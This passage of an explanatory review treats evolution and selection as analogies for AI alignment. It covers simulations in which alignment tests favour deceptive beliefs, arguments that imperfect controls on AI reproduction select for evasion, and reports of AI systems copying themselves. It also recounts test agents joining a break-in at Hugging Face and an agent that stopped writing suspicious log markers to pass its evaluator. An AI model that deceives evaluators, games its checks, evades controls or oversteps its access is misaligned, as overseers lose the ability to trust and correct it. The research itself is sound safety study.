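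Singh and colleagues quote Larry Samuelson and Jeroen Swinkels (2006), who conclude that an agent with a perfect understanding of the world would do strictly better if it wanted only to maximise its expected number of descendants. Without that understanding, there is evolutionary value in wanting intermediate things, such as food and sex. The thirsty agent, for example, did better with a dislike of thirst because it didn't know that drinking would let it eat.

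In this account, the gap between what people want and what selection favoured is partly a good solution to ignorance, and stronger or longer selection wouldn't necessarily have removed it. The solution works as long as the inherited values fit the world. A taste for sugar suited a world where sugar was scarce, but it can make people ill now that sugar is plentiful.

### Was fitness ever the target?

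In *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target*, Kaj Sotala (2023) rejects the description of evolution that the warning relies on. Selection favours particular traits in particular conditions. On one Galápagos island, finches with large beaks survived better during a drought in 1977, and finches with small beaks did better after heavy rains a few years later. Fitness measures how strongly selection favoured each trait at the time, and was not a further trait for the finches to acquire. On this view, human ancestors were selected for liking food, seeking partners and caring for children, and their descendants still do all three in modern cities. Sotala concludes that evolution is, if anything, evidence that selected traits carry over well to new surroundings.

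This is a good objection to saying that evolution wanted copies of genes and failed to get them, but the warning doesn't depend on that claim. Lineages that left more copies of their genes replaced those that left fewer, and this process produced people who don't pursue copies. Unlike natural conditions, a designer's fitness function usually stays fixed for a whole run, so it makes more sense to ask whether agents come to pursue it.

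Sotala's objection matters more for what a designer should expect. Human history is encouraging if the designer wants agents to keep a habit, such as caring for the young. The same history is discouraging if the designer wants them to keep a quantity high by whatever means the circumstances require, because people use contraception.

### Eight billion copies

Jacob Cannell's *Evolution Solved Alignment* (2023) accepts inclusive fitness as the measure and argues that humans score extremely well on it. There are over eight billion people and at most a few hundred thousand chimpanzees, our closest living relatives, a ratio of well over 20,000 to one. The number of human genomes grew enormously even though human brains brought language, farming and medicine, any of which could have led people away from reproduction. Cannell argues that we would call an AI project a success if the AI served its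 designer's goal as well as human brains have served human genes.

The numbers do refute a stronger version of the warning, in which an intelligent agent with proxy goals soon ruins what it was selected for. Wanting food, safety and healthy children has so far spread human genes very well. Much of the recent population growth came from keeping more children alive, which parents wanted anyway.

Population growth is weaker evidence about human dispositions, because a population can keep growing for decades after people begin to want fewer children. By United Nations estimates, women in more than half of all countries now have too few children to replace the population. Selection may still respond, since the wish for a large family should become more common if it is partly heritable. But it has had little time to do so, because the contraceptive pill went on sale only in 1960, two or three generations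 ago. If developers stop training an AI model and then release it, no comparable process will correct its dispositions.

Cannell and the critics could agree on all of these figures, which describe the present population, and still disagree about the future. For instance, they disagree about whether people with much better technology would keep copying their DNA or would replace their bodies with something they liked better.

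### What training changes

In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), the AI researcher Quintin Pope objects to the comparison itself. He was answering a claim about abilities. The "sharp left turn" is a hypothetical point at which an AI's abilities suddenly leap while whatever made it behave well fails to keep up. Supporters of the idea point out that evolution built human brains slowly, but those brains then learned far faster than evolution could. They expect training to produce a similar fast learner inside an AI.

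Pope replies that the human leap had a cause that AI training lacks. Animals go through billions of learning steps in their lives, but nearly everything they learn is lost when they die. Evolution then makes one slight change to the genes of the next generation. Human culture let people pass on what they had learned, so knowledge began to accumulate at the speed of learning instead of the speed of evolution. Training a neural network already stores every update in the network, so it can't produce a similar leap by starting to retain what was learned. Critics reply that other animals also learn from each other, so the loss was never complete, and that explaining the human leap doesn't rule out another leap with a different cause.

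The same difference affects the argument about wants, because genes do not contain a person's values. They build a brain with reward circuits, and the person acquires values by learning. Training changes the weights that produce a model's behaviour, which makes it more like a person's learning than like evolution. On that comparison, the relation between evolution and human wants is weak evidence of how closely a model's goals will match its training score. Pope has also argued that people acquire modern tastes, such as a love of ice cream, by trying things and finding them rewarding, rather than by pursuing old goals that go wrong in new surroundings. On this view, the remedy in training is to avoid rewarding bad behaviour.

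The systems described so far fall on both sides of this line:

| Agents | What selection or training changes directly | Do the agents then learn from an inherited reward? |
|---|---|---|
| Food-sharing robots | The weights that drive behaviour | No |
| Ackley and Littman's agents | The rating network and the starting weights | Yes |
| Agents seeking water or worms | The reward function | Yes |
| Human beings | Genes, which build the brain and its reward circuits | Yes |
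| Language models trained with GRPO or evolution strategies | The weights that produce replies | Normally no |

Pope is therefore distinguishing two kinds of selection, and "evolutionary" is not quite the right name for either. A robot whose genotype is a list of weights belongs in the same category as a language model. The thirsty agent is a poor guide to both, because the score shapes their behaviour without a separate learner in between.

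But even if training is compared with a person's learning, what an agent is scored on can still differ from what it wants. Many people refuse addictive drugs that would strongly stimulate their reward circuits, because they care about their work or their children. Learning seems to have given them goals about the world that were shaped by past rewards but are distinct from them. A designer could find this reassuring or see it as another example of a criterion producing agents that pursue something else, depending on what the designer hopes for.

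### Where the disagreement lies

Everyone in this debate agrees that people don't aim at inclusive fitness and that their actual desires once served it well. Some of the dispute is about words, such as whether a process without intentions can have a target. The rest is about two questions about trained agents that can't be answered from human history. The first is whether adjusting weights directly leaves less room for proxy goals than building a learner and letting it learn. The second is how differently an agent with proxy goals would act once it had options that never came up in training. Direct selection of weights left the wrong rule in place in Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune's food-and-poison networks, but those networks had nothing that worked like a goal, so they can't show how often direct selection leaves the wrong goal in place.

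The economists' result suggests another difference between human ancestors and language models. Human ancestors ended up with many separate tastes partly because they couldn't know what selection favoured. A language model may have read about how developers score models like it, and may be able to infer its own fitness function from the task. The more it understands, the less selection needs to rely on proxies, and the more of an advantage an agent that simply wants a high score has over one with a fixed set of tastes. Such an agent would not be an example of Yudkowsky's warning, since it would want exactly what it was selected for. But it could be worse for the designer, whose fitness function is only a proxy, because an agent that wants the score has a reason to look for every exploit.

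## Populations of AI models selected for good conduct

Natural selection produced at least one species that cares about honesty, fairness and the suffering of strangers, so a designer might hope to breed an AI with good values in the same way. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave two reasons against this in *Superintelligence* (2014). First, a powerful search may find a mind that satisfies the written criterion without having the values the designer wanted. A criterion that captured those values completely would prevent this, but anyone who could write one would already have solved the problem of giving an AI good values. Second, Bostrom thought the process might be cruel, because natural evolution involved immense suffering and a program that created and deleted huge numbers of minds like ours might repeat it.

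A breeder doesn't always need a complete criterion, though. Muir bred gentler hens without defining gentleness, because hens in peaceful cages laid more eggs. Breeding good values into AI could work if something easy to measure depended on those values as reliably as egg production depended on gentleness.

Safety benchmarks are the obvious criterion for selection. *AgentBreeder* (Rosser and Foerster, 2025) evolved scaffolds, the software that combines several language models into a team, and scored them on both ability and safety. Safety scores rose by an average of 79.4%, while ability scores stayed level or improved. Bostrom's first objection still applies, because a benchmark is a written criterion, and a scaffold could score well on it but behave badly elsewhere.

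### Breeders and ecosystems

Selection can act on AI systems even if nobody sets out to breed them. Companies build new models with the data, designs and training methods of earlier ones that succeeded, and abandon the rest. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, argues that this competition favours undesirable traits. A company or an army may gain an advantage from AI systems that take over human roles, deceive others and acquire power, and its rivals then have to follow. *The Selfish Machine* contrasts this argument, which implies that AI systems have begun to evolve by natural selection, with the AI pioneer Yann LeCun's reassurance that they have no need of a survival instinct because they did not evolve that way.

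Müller, Steels and Szathmáry took up the argument in *Evolvable AI*, published in PNAS in April 2026. They distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the fitness criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment and human control erodes. This distinction resembles the one between explicit and implicit selection. They argue that in ecosystems, selfish replication reliably leads to cheating, parasitism and deception, even in very simple systems. Tierra's parasites are an example.

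Breeding can go wrong too, because AI developers select for cognitive ability, which may help a system escape, unlike the milk and wool for which farmers have bred cows and sheep. The three researchers also warn that any imperfect control over reproduction selects for ways around it, according to *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a summary from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, where Szathmáry works. If a safeguard stops 99 out of 100 unauthorised copies, a variant that evades it leaves a hundred times as many copies as one that doesn't. A stricter safeguard increases this advantage, although it also leaves fewer variants in which evasion could arise. The researchers conclude that human control over AI reproduction must be centralised and complete.

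The philosopher Maarten Boudry thinks such warnings overstate how close this danger is. In *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), he argues that selection alone doesn't make AI selfish, because the outcome depends on the selection pressures and on who controls reproduction. In *What Does AI Want?*, he adds that a moth's deceptive wing pattern spreads because deceiving predators helps the moth's genes multiply. A deployed language model gets no such benefit, since its propagation doesn't depend on deceiving anyone.

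In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argue that developers can judge a complex system only by its behaviour, and that tests of behaviour easily miss rare catastrophic failures. To be 95% sure that a failure happens less than once in a million uses, a developer would need about three million trials without a failure. They also point to experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions, or broke into other computers to do so. They accept that these abilities did not evolve, but think the abilities could start an ecosystem scenario.

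If flattering or misleading answers make a product more popular, the company may reuse the training methods that produced them. Deception would then affect which lineages continue, even though people still control every step and, as Boudry rightly says, an individual model gains nothing by deceiving a user. This is a breeder scenario in which customers supply part of the fitness function, perhaps without knowing what they are selecting for.

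### Cooperation that pays

A more hopeful evolutionary argument is that humans probably became cooperative because cooperation benefited them, and it may benefit AI systems too. Sekatskaya (2026), in *Against Coercion*, calls the result "natural alignment", meaning that an AI arrives at the same moral values as people without being forced to. Sekatskaya thinks evolution could lead to a similar morality again, but not under the present approach to AI safety, because an autonomous agent would have little reason to preserve norms that people had used to suppress it.

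The argument also does not establish whom the agents would cooperate with. Cooperation benefits an agent when the other party can return a favour or withhold one. AI systems that depended on each other might evolve to be scrupulously honest among themselves but have no concern for people. Samuel Butler reasoned similarly in 1863, when he suggested that machines would treat people kindly because they needed them. Several researchers have now modelled what happens when AI systems reproduce according to how well they do on tests, satisfy people, or trade with each other.

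### Beliefs that pass a test

*Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (Eicher, 2026) simulates a population of models selected by an alignment test. Each model is a collection of "beliefs", and each belief has two numbers, a test signal, which is its effect on the model's score, and a true value, which is how much good or harm it does in use. A model's fitness is the average signal of the beliefs that the test questions activate, and selection never uses the true values.

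A belief counts as deceptive if its signal is positive and its true value is negative. The simulated models have no intentions, and neither did the Avida organisms that stopped replicating when tested.

In the simplest version, signals and values both follow bell curves centred on zero, with a correlation of *ρ*. The share of beliefs that are deceptive at the start is then

$$R = \frac{1}{4} - \frac{\arcsin(\rho)}{2\pi}$$

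If the test is unrelated to true value, *ρ* is 0 and the four combinations of positive and negative are equally common, so a quarter of the beliefs are deceptive. At *ρ* = 0.5, arcsin(*ρ*) is π/6, so the share is 1/4 − 1/12, or 1/6. Half of all beliefs have a positive signal, so deceptive beliefs are twice as common among those that the test favours:

| Correlation between signal and value | Deceptive share of all beliefs | Deceptive share of beliefs with a positive signal |
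|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25.0% | 50.0% |
| 0.5 | 16.7% | 33.3% |
| 0.8 | 10.2% | 20.5% |
| 0.95 | 5.1% | 10.1% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% |

Even with a correlation of 0.8, which would be excellent for most tests, one in five of the beliefs the test favours would do harm.

Eicher then let the models reproduce. A model's chance of becoming a parent was proportional to *e*^(*βF*), where *F* is its fitness and *β* sets the selection pressure. At *β* = 15, a model that scored 0.1 higher than another was about 4.5 times as likely to be a parent. At first the offspring were exact copies. Over 50 runs per setting, the final test score averaged about 0.4 whatever the correlation *ρ* was, so a developer who saw only the scores could not have told a useless test from a perfect one. The true value rose from −0.03 when *ρ* was 0 to 0.40 when it was 1, and the share of deceptive beliefs fell from 35% to zero.

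A later version drew beliefs from three clusters. Benign beliefs had an average value and signal of 0.7. Deceptive beliefs had the same average signal but an average value of −0.7, so the test could not distinguish the two. Neutral beliefs were close to zero on both. Selection mostly removed the neutral beliefs. When all three clusters were equally common at the start, the final population had an average value of almost exactly zero, as expected if it held equal numbers of benign and deceptive beliefs.

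The two percentages that trouble Eicher measure different things. The deceptive cluster supplied 10% of the beliefs, while 32% is the share of all final beliefs that were deceptive. Neutral beliefs had an average value of only 0.1, so some were slightly harmful and counted as deceptive if their signal was positive. Part of the apparent increase probably comes from neutral beliefs that met the definition of deceptive from the start.

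Mutation, which replaced some inherited beliefs with random ones, raised the final score from 0.70 to 0.96 at *β* = 15. True value in use did not rise with the score. It was −0.06 under weak selection and −0.08 under strong selection.

Finally, Eicher tried several changes to this process. Revising the test to target common deceptive beliefs lowered true value by 0.06. Making the evaluator more accurate over time reduced the deceptive share by 4.4 percentage points but lowered the test score by 0.10, and the 0.05 gain in true value was not quite statistically significant. Only the combination of a revised test, a more accurate evaluator and mutation raised true value (by 0.12) while keeping the test score about the same (−0.006). It also reduced the deceptive share by 8.7 points. Eicher's conclusion lists fitness among the improvements, but the change in score was not significant.

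Eicher didn't test the measures in pairs, so one of the three may have contributed nothing. More seriously, the simulation makes the evaluator more accurate simply by raising *ρ*. In reality, somebody would have to find out which behaviours do harm in use, the difficulty Bostrom pointed out.

### Why a lineage that always does the task dies out

Eicher's simulation applies the same test to every generation. In *Alignment by Socialization*, Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026) ask what happens when the environment sometimes rewards completing a task and sometimes rewards following a rule. For example, when users ask an assistant to share a document, it must either complete the task by sending the document or show good conduct by withholding it.

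Suppose that sending the document is the rewarded action in 80% of generations and withholding it is the rewarded action in the other 20%. All copies of the assistant face the same verdict. Each copy that took the rewarded action leaves *m* copies in the next generation, and the others leave none. If a share *f* of the lineage sends the document, the lineage grows by a factor of *mf* in a task generation and *m*(1 − *f*) in a conduct generation. Its long-run growth rate is the average logarithm of these factors:

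$$I(f) = \log m + 0.8 \log f + 0.2 \log(1-f)$$

This is highest when *f* is 0.8, so the best mixture matches how often the environment rewards each action. If every rewarded copy leaves two others, the results are:

| Copies that do the task | Chance that a given copy is rewarded | Long-run growth per generation |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | × 1.00 |
| 80% | 68% | × 1.21 |
| 95% | 77% | × 1.05 |
| 99% | 79% | × 0.79 |
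| 100% | 80% | Dies out, after 5 generations on average |

An individual copy does best by always sending the document. But if every copy does so, the first generation that rewards withholding wipes out the lineage. If 99% of copies send it, the lineage survives, but each generation that rewards withholding cuts it to 2% of its former size, and it shrinks in the long run. Investors spread their money to avoid the same kind of loss.

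The result holds only if all copies share the same fate. If each copy served a different customer who judged it separately, good and bad verdicts would average out within each generation, and always doing the task would be the best policy. If each generation had a 50% chance of a single verdict applying to all copies, the best share would be 88%. Good conduct therefore survives in this model as insurance against events that affect a whole family of AI systems, such as a ban after a scandal.

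This good conduct is also limited, because the 20% of copies that withhold the document do so without any information that withholding is right this time. The copies can do better only if they can distinguish the circumstances. Brennan and colleagues allow for this by letting the agent observe which of many situations it is in, each with its own reward frequency. In situations where people never reward the task, the best lineage never does it.

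Setting fixed weights for the task and the rule doesn't achieve this. In one example, the policy does the task with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(2.18\,u_T - 2.98\,u_C)}}$$

where *u*<sub>T</sub> is how much is at stake in the task and *u*<sub>C</sub> is how much is at stake in the rule. These are the best weights for an environment where people never reward the task once *u*<sub>C</sub> reaches 2. Yet with *u*<sub>C</sub> at 2.5, the policy breaks the rule about 0.5% of the time when the task stakes are 1, 29% when they are 3 and 97% when they are 5. A valuable enough task can buy a violation of any rule.

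### How training can undo learned conduct

Brennan and colleagues compare the fixed weights with a policy that learns from what people reward. In each situation, the policy counts how often the situation has arisen (*n*) and how often people rewarded the task (*k*). With the simplest starting assumption, it then does the task with probability

$$f = \frac{1+k}{2+n}$$

With enough experience, this process, which Brennan and colleagues call socialization, converges to the frequencies that people reward, including zero for things they never reward. The stakes don't appear in the formula, so a more valuable task doesn't make a violation more likely.

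The same rule allows later training to undo the conduct. Suppose the developers move the agent to a sandbox, a test environment that rewards only task completion. Every sandbox trial then adds one to both *k* and *n*. The table applies the formula to agents that people had always rewarded for withholding the document:

| Earlier experience | Violations before the sandbox | After 10 sandbox trials | After 100 | After 1,000 |
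|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 trials with people | 1.0% | 9.8% | 50% | 91% |
| 1,000 trials with people | 0.1% | 1.1% | 9.2% | 50% |
| 1,000 trials, but only the latest 50 count | 1.9% | 21% | 98% | 98% |

Reversing ten times as much experience takes ten times as many sandbox trials. But violations become more common long before the agent's usual behaviour changes. If a company runs 10,000 copies with a violation rate of 1.1%, about 110 of them break the rule. An agent with a short memory soon loses all the benefit of its earlier experience.

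Developers could instead build in an absolute prohibition, which no later experience can weaken. This is better if a single violation could end the deployment and the developers are confident the rule is right. If they are wrong, the agent can't learn the exception, and in the model its lineage dies out the first time people reward the prohibited action.

Brennan and colleagues relate their model to an incident at OpenAI in the summer of 2026. About 1,200 agents were taking a cybersecurity test, and some 700 of them took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Their only measure of success was capturing a "flag" from a target program, and the intended route was closed for 30% to 40% of the targets. An environment that rewards only captured flags would favour agents that always do the task. But Brennan and colleagues acknowledge that the incident doesn't establish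 how these agents acquired their behaviour. Investigators also found agents that refused or showed restraint.

### When helping people pays

Brennan and colleagues assume that people sometimes reward good conduct. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, ask how selective those rewards have to be. In their model, an aligned AI system spends a fraction *c* of its resources on helping people, while a self-directed one spends everything on making more copies. Occasionally a shock, such as a failure of shared infrastructure, hits every copy in a lineage at once. People then restore some of the copies.

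The important quantity is the targeting accuracy *s*. People restore an aligned copy with probability *s* and a self-directed one with probability 1 − *s*. Part of the paper's first theorem is that if *s* is one half, selection favours no alignment at all, however much good the aligned systems do. They may make humanity richer and better able to support AI, but every lineage benefits equally from that, while only the aligned ones gave something up to produce it.

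People can also reward aligned systems in normal times. If the reward is a fraction *B* of what a self-directed copy produces, selection favours complete alignment when

$$(2s-1)\,B \ge c$$

This has the same form as Hamilton's rule, with targeting accuracy in place of relatedness. If helping costs 5% of a system's resources and people target their rewards with 90% accuracy, a reward of 6.25% is enough.

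Without such rewards, alignment can still survive as insurance against shocks. If a shock occurs with probability *p* per generation, and *h* is the AI lineage's ability to restore itself divided by people's ability to restore it, the share of aligned behaviour that selection favours is

$$f^* = \frac{p}{c} - (1-p)\,\frac{(1-s)+h}{2s-1}$$

or zero if this is negative. (It can't exceed 1 either.) The table uses a shock probability of 2% and a cost of 5%, which is an invented figure:

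| Targeting accuracy | AI's ability to restore itself, relative to people's | Aligned share |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 40% |
| 90% | 0 | 28% |
| 75% | 0 | 0% |
| 100% | 0.2 | 20% |
| 90% | 0.2 | 3% |
| 100% | 0.5 | 0% |

Alignment disappears when accuracy falls below about 78%, even though the AI lineage still depends completely on people. Butler's machines would therefore have a reason to be kind only if people could identify the kind ones and helped them first.

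Lo and Zhao expect both conditions to weaken over time. AI lineages that invest in restoring themselves need people less, and a growing AI population spreads people's limited capacity to help over more systems. Checking how AI systems behave takes effort, but everybody shares the benefits, so people have an incentive to leave it to others.

Punishing self-directed systems helps only within limits. Self-direction remains advantageous if the punishment is too weak, while punishment that is too strong makes it worthwhile for systems to put effort into looking aligned or evading control. Alignment that exists only because of restrictions also erodes after people lift them.

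Partial alignment also does not guarantee that people survive. In the model, aligned behaviour raises human population growth and self-directed behaviour lowers it. If the two effects are equally strong, an AI population that is 40% aligned does more harm than good, and the harm grows as AI becomes more abundant.

The model leaves out AIs that help people because they care about them. It also treats shocks as the main source of human influence. If a generation lasts six months, a 2% chance of a shock per generation means one every 25 years on average, which is a long time for companies that compete every month to keep paying for insurance.

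### Hunter-gatherers played by language models

The agents in these models follow formulas, but other researchers have let language models make the decisions. In *Why Are We Moral?*, Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2025) simulated a prehistoric society in which agents could gather plants, hunt, share food, talk, rob and fight. Plants were safe but not very nourishing. Large animals provided more food but could injure a hunter, so agents benefited from hunting in groups.

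A prompt gave each agent one of four moral types. Selfish agents cared only about themselves, and kin-focused agents also cared about their relatives. Reciprocal agents cared about those who showed similar concern for others, and universal agents cared about everyone. Children always inherited their parent's type.

Across 20 runs in four settings, selfish agents did badly, while reciprocal and universal agents survived most consistently. The settings differed in whether agents could see each other's moral types and how much time they had to talk before acting. A reciprocal agent, unlike a universal one, has to work out who deserves its help, and the effort of doing so partly determined which type won. Zhou and colleagues also report a "self-purging" effect among the selfish agents.

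The selfish agents had a severe handicap, which weakens this result as evidence that morality evolves because it is advantageous. Newborns were so weak that they usually needed food from a parent, and Zhou and colleagues defined selfish agents as ones that reproduce but don't look after their young. Selfish families could therefore die out even if nobody punished selfishness and cooperative hunting brought no advantage. Kin-focused agents, who did feed their children, are a fairer comparison for judging the value of helping strangers.

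The simulation also had no mutation, so a selfish child could never be born into a generous family and live off its neighbours' help. The agents helped only other agents, who could hunt beside them the next day. The simulation had no equivalent of people who depend on AI systems and have nothing to offer in return.

### Farmers who share their beer

Chassang's *Interactive Alignment* (2026) studies that case. AI farmers grow either hops or barley and must trade with each other to make beer. Each farmer then decides how much beer to give to people and how much to spend on acquiring more farms. People do no work, and their only control comes from having written the farmers' first "constitutions", short lists of principles that a language model consults before every decision.

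After each round, the farmers revise their constitutions based on recent results. Each constitution is a list with a maximum length, so useful advice about seeds leaves less room for the principle of sharing with people. Repeated revisions aimed at better performance can weaken that principle, merge it with a growth target or remove it, even if the farmer never turns against people.

Simple altruists, who gave away at least half of their beer and traded with anyone, disappeared quickly because selfish farmers could invest more of theirs. In a simplified calculation where altruists invest half of their beer and selfish farmers invest all of it, the ratio of selfish farmers to altruists doubles each time the population replaces itself. If selfish farmers start as 1% of the population, they become a majority after seven replacements.

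Chassang then tried enforcers, who share with people and refuse to trade with farmers who don't. Suppose a fraction *x* of farmers are enforcers and the rest are selfish. Trading partners meet at random, so an enforcer makes beer a fraction *x* of the time and invests half of it, while a selfish farmer makes beer a fraction 1 − *x* of the time and invests it all. The enforcers grow faster if

$$\frac{x}{2} > 1 - x$$

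which means that they need more than two thirds of the population. Below that, their refusal to trade hurts them more than it hurts the selfish farmers.

Unconditional altruists also weaken this arrangement. In a population of enforcers they do as well as everyone else, so they can become common by chance. Once they make up more than half the population, a selfish newcomer can prosper by trading with them. Recursive enforcers try to prevent this by trading only with farmers who are as strict as they are. In Chassang's mathematical model, a population of recursive enforcers can resist a few invaders, but not the repeated mutations of a finite population.

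In the simulation with language models, both kinds of enforcer sustained sharing for longer than the altruists did, but alignment eventually collapsed with both. The collapse came later under recursive enforcement and was steeper.

"Pragmatic" enforcers maintained a higher level of sharing for longer than any of the other farmers. They share and exclude others only when farmers like them are a large enough majority. When they are in the minority they keep their beer, so selection doesn't penalise them for sharing. But people then receive nothing from them, and this may be when people need the beer most.

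All of the enforcers rely on reading a trading partner's constitution. Real developers could publish the principles they give their models, but a model may not follow them, and a company could publish one set and use another. Selection would then favour farmers who have a generous constitution but keep their beer, much as Eicher's test favours beliefs that send a good signal but have a harmful effect.

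This simulation is a harder test of cooperation than the hunter-gatherer society. A hunter who shares meat strengthens a future hunting partner, but beer given to people never helps any farmer expand. Human groups that punish cheats can outcompete other groups because their members work together better, but a group of farmers that enforces sharing with people has no such advantage over a group that keeps all its beer.

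### Missing measurements

Nobody has tested any of these models on deployed AI systems. Zhou and colleagues and Chassang used real language models, but only to play characters in a game, and reproduction meant copying a prompt rather than a trained model. Brennan and colleagues ran experiments with small neural networks and say these do not establish that the same mechanisms govern deployed language models. The table lists an assumption behind each result and a measurement that would help check it.

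| Work | Assumption | Measurement needed |
|---|---|---|
| Eicher | Test signals and true values have a fixed or steadily improving correlation | How well safety scores predict harm after release |
| Brennan and colleagues | Every copy faces the same verdict | How often misconduct ends a whole model family rather than one contract |
| Lo and Zhao | People can favour aligned systems after a failure | How accurately people identify those systems, and whether they act on it |
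| Zhou and colleagues | Moral types pass unchanged from parent to child | How much of a model's conduct survives in its successors |
| Chassang | Agents can read each other's principles | How well written principles predict a model's behaviour |

Most of these measurements require knowing which systems descend from which. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, argue that regulators will struggle to use the distinction between breeders and ecosystems until somebody can measure it. They would check whether a system can create new instances by itself, whether changes to it persist, how variation arises, what selects among the variants, and what the system can reach, such as cloud computers or company accounts. They also want developers of high-impact agents to keep lineage records of prompts, memories, tools, reward models and merged models. With such records,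 researchers could compare the conduct of lineages that companies continued with that of lineages they dropped.

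## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The table sets one example from each kind of system side by side.

| Case | Intended goal | Fitness function or selection rule | What evolved | Where the gap lay | How people found it | What fixed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sims's land creatures | Walking | Average ground speed | Tall bodies that fell over | Measure | Watching them move | Letting bodies settle before scoring |
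| Thompson's circuit | Telling two tones apart, for a manufacturer on any chip | Difference in output voltage | A circuit tied to one corner of one chip | Test conditions | Moving, heating and cooling it | Later test environment with several chips and temperatures |
| GenProg's patches | Correct repairs | Number of tests passed | Mostly deleted features | Test data and the scripts that judged them | Outsiders reran the tests and read the patches | Better tests removed bad patches but produced no correct ones |
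| Ofria's digital organisms | Level replication rates | Deleting mutants that replicated faster in a separate test | Organisms that stopped replicating in the test | Test data | Replication rates rose anyway | Tracking rates along lineages |
| Maze robots | Reaching the exit | Straight-line distance to the exit | Robots stuck in dead ends | Measure | 37 of 40 runs failed | Selecting for novelty |
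| Q*bert agent | Playing well | The game's score | Repeated use of a bug on the first level | Simulator (the game's own code) | A score about 40 times the record | No fix reported |
| Agent 114 of the Darwin Gödel Machine | An agent that doesn't invent tool use | No suspicious markers in its log | An agent that stopped writing the markers | Evaluator's code, which trusted an editable log | Reading the agent's code | No fix tested |
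| Quail in mixed cages | Heavier birds | Each bird's estimated inherited weight | Little gain and more deaths | Level of selection | Comparison with family cages | Caging relatives together |
| Human beings | None | None written | Wants for food, sex, status and much else | No designer, so no gap of this kind | – | – |
| Eicher's simulated models | Beliefs that do good in use | Score on an alignment test | Harmful beliefs alongside good ones | Test data | The simulation recorded true values | A partial fix from three changes together |

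Five rows describe exploits in the strict sense: the falling creatures, the deleted features, the organisms that stopped replicating in the test, the Q*bert bug and the missing markers. The maze robots failed differently, because they scored badly even on their own fitness function. Thompson's circuit worked, but only in conditions like those it had evolved in. The quail breeders measured weight correctly but lost most of the possible gain because of how they grouped the birds.

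The problem showed up in the search's own numbers for Ofria's organisms, the maze robots and the Q*bert agent. In most of the other cases, someone had to examine something that selection had not used, such as a creature's movements, the source code, another part of the chip or a second flock.

### The Price equation

Selecting on a score also changes traits that nobody scores. In 1970 George Price, a former Manhattan Project chemist and science journalist who had taken up evolutionary theory, published an equation that covers both kinds of trait. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, gives it in a form equivalent to

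$$\Delta \bar{z} = \text{Cov}(w, z) + \text{E}(w\,\Delta z)$$

Here *z* is any numerical trait, and Δ*z̄* is the change in its average from parents to offspring. A parent's relative fitness *w* is its number of offspring divided by the population's average, and Δ*z* is how much its offspring differ from it in *z*. The covariance is positive if candidates with more of the trait leave more offspring. Gardner calls the first term selection and the second transmission.

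The equation is an identity. Subtracting the parents' average, E(*z*), from the offspring's, E(*w*(*z* + Δ*z*)), gives E(*wz*) − E(*z*) + E(*w*Δ*z*). Since *w* averages 1, E(*wz*) − E(*z*) is the covariance of *w* and *z*, and E(*w*Δ*z*) is the second term.

In a hypothetical example, a designer scores four robot controllers by distance travelled, and only the top two produce offspring. The designer also wants the robots to stay on their feet, but the score doesn't include this.

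| Controller | Distance | *w* | Share of the trial on its feet |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 m | 0 | 90% |
| B | 4 m | 2 | 60% |
| C | 3 m | 2 | 80% |
| D | 2 m | 0 | 70% |

The four average 75% and the two parents average 70%, so the covariance is −5 percentage points. If mutation makes the offspring another 4 points worse than their parents, the offspring average 66%. The fitness function affects this result only through *w*. To find out how selection affects an unscored goal, the designer has to know how the goal varies with the number of offspring, which can't be worked out from the scores alone.

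An ability also tends to decline when its covariance with fitness is zero, because random changes damage a working ability more often than they improve it. *Natural selection. III. Selection versus transmission and the levels of selection* (2011) describes a balance between improvement by selection and decay in transmission, and without selection only the decay remains.

An unscored trait can also change because it is tied to a scored one. *Visualizing genetic constraints* (2013) gives the example of selecting for shorter height, which also makes the parents lighter on average. Lehman and colleagues describe a case from Aevol, a simulation of evolving genomes, in which organisms could secrete a substance that helped their neighbours. When the researchers increased the penalty for producing it, most populations quickly stopped. Some consistently kept secreting it because their secretion genes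 overlapped with genes for metabolism, so a mutation could hardly remove the former without ruining the latter.

Selection can even favour a trait for its effect on transmission. Lehman and colleagues describe how evolved computer programs fill up with code that does nothing. This code doesn't improve a program's score, but it makes random changes more likely to be harmless, so programs with more of it have more undamaged offspring. The programs grew until testing them made the search very slow.

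The covariance also has to involve the inherited part of the trait. Hajduk, Walling and colleagues (2020), in *The ‘algebra of evolution’*, studied 3,808 nestlings of the superb fairy-wren, an Australian bird, over 26 breeding seasons. Heavier nestlings survived more often, and weight is partly inherited, yet they found no genetic link between weight and survival. Some years, and some parts of the season, were better for both weight and survival. A designer who notices that high-scoring robots also behave well could be misled in the same way if an easy trial produced both results.

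Critics have compared Price's equation to the footballer's remark that a team wins by scoring more goals than its opponents. Gardner accepts that the equation predicts nothing by itself but defends it as a general definition of selection. This limitation matters to designers because the covariance describes one population in one generation. Selection changes the population, so the covariance in the next generation may have the opposite sign.

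### A good proxy and a rare exploit

Suppose that the proxy and the goal both follow bell curves, with a correlation of 0.8, and that both are measured in standard deviations from the average. Lecture slides from the University of Washington (2020) list how far a selected group lies above the average on the trait used to select it. For the top 1% the figure is 2.665. Each standard deviation on the proxy goes with 0.8 of a standard deviation on the goal, so the same group's average on the goal is

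$$0.8 \times 2.665 \approx 2.13$$

| Share selected | Average on the proxy | Average on the goal | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.16 |
| 10% | 1.76 | 1.40 | 0.35 |
| 1% | 2.67 | 2.13 | 0.53 |
| 0.5% | 2.89 | 2.31 | 0.58 |

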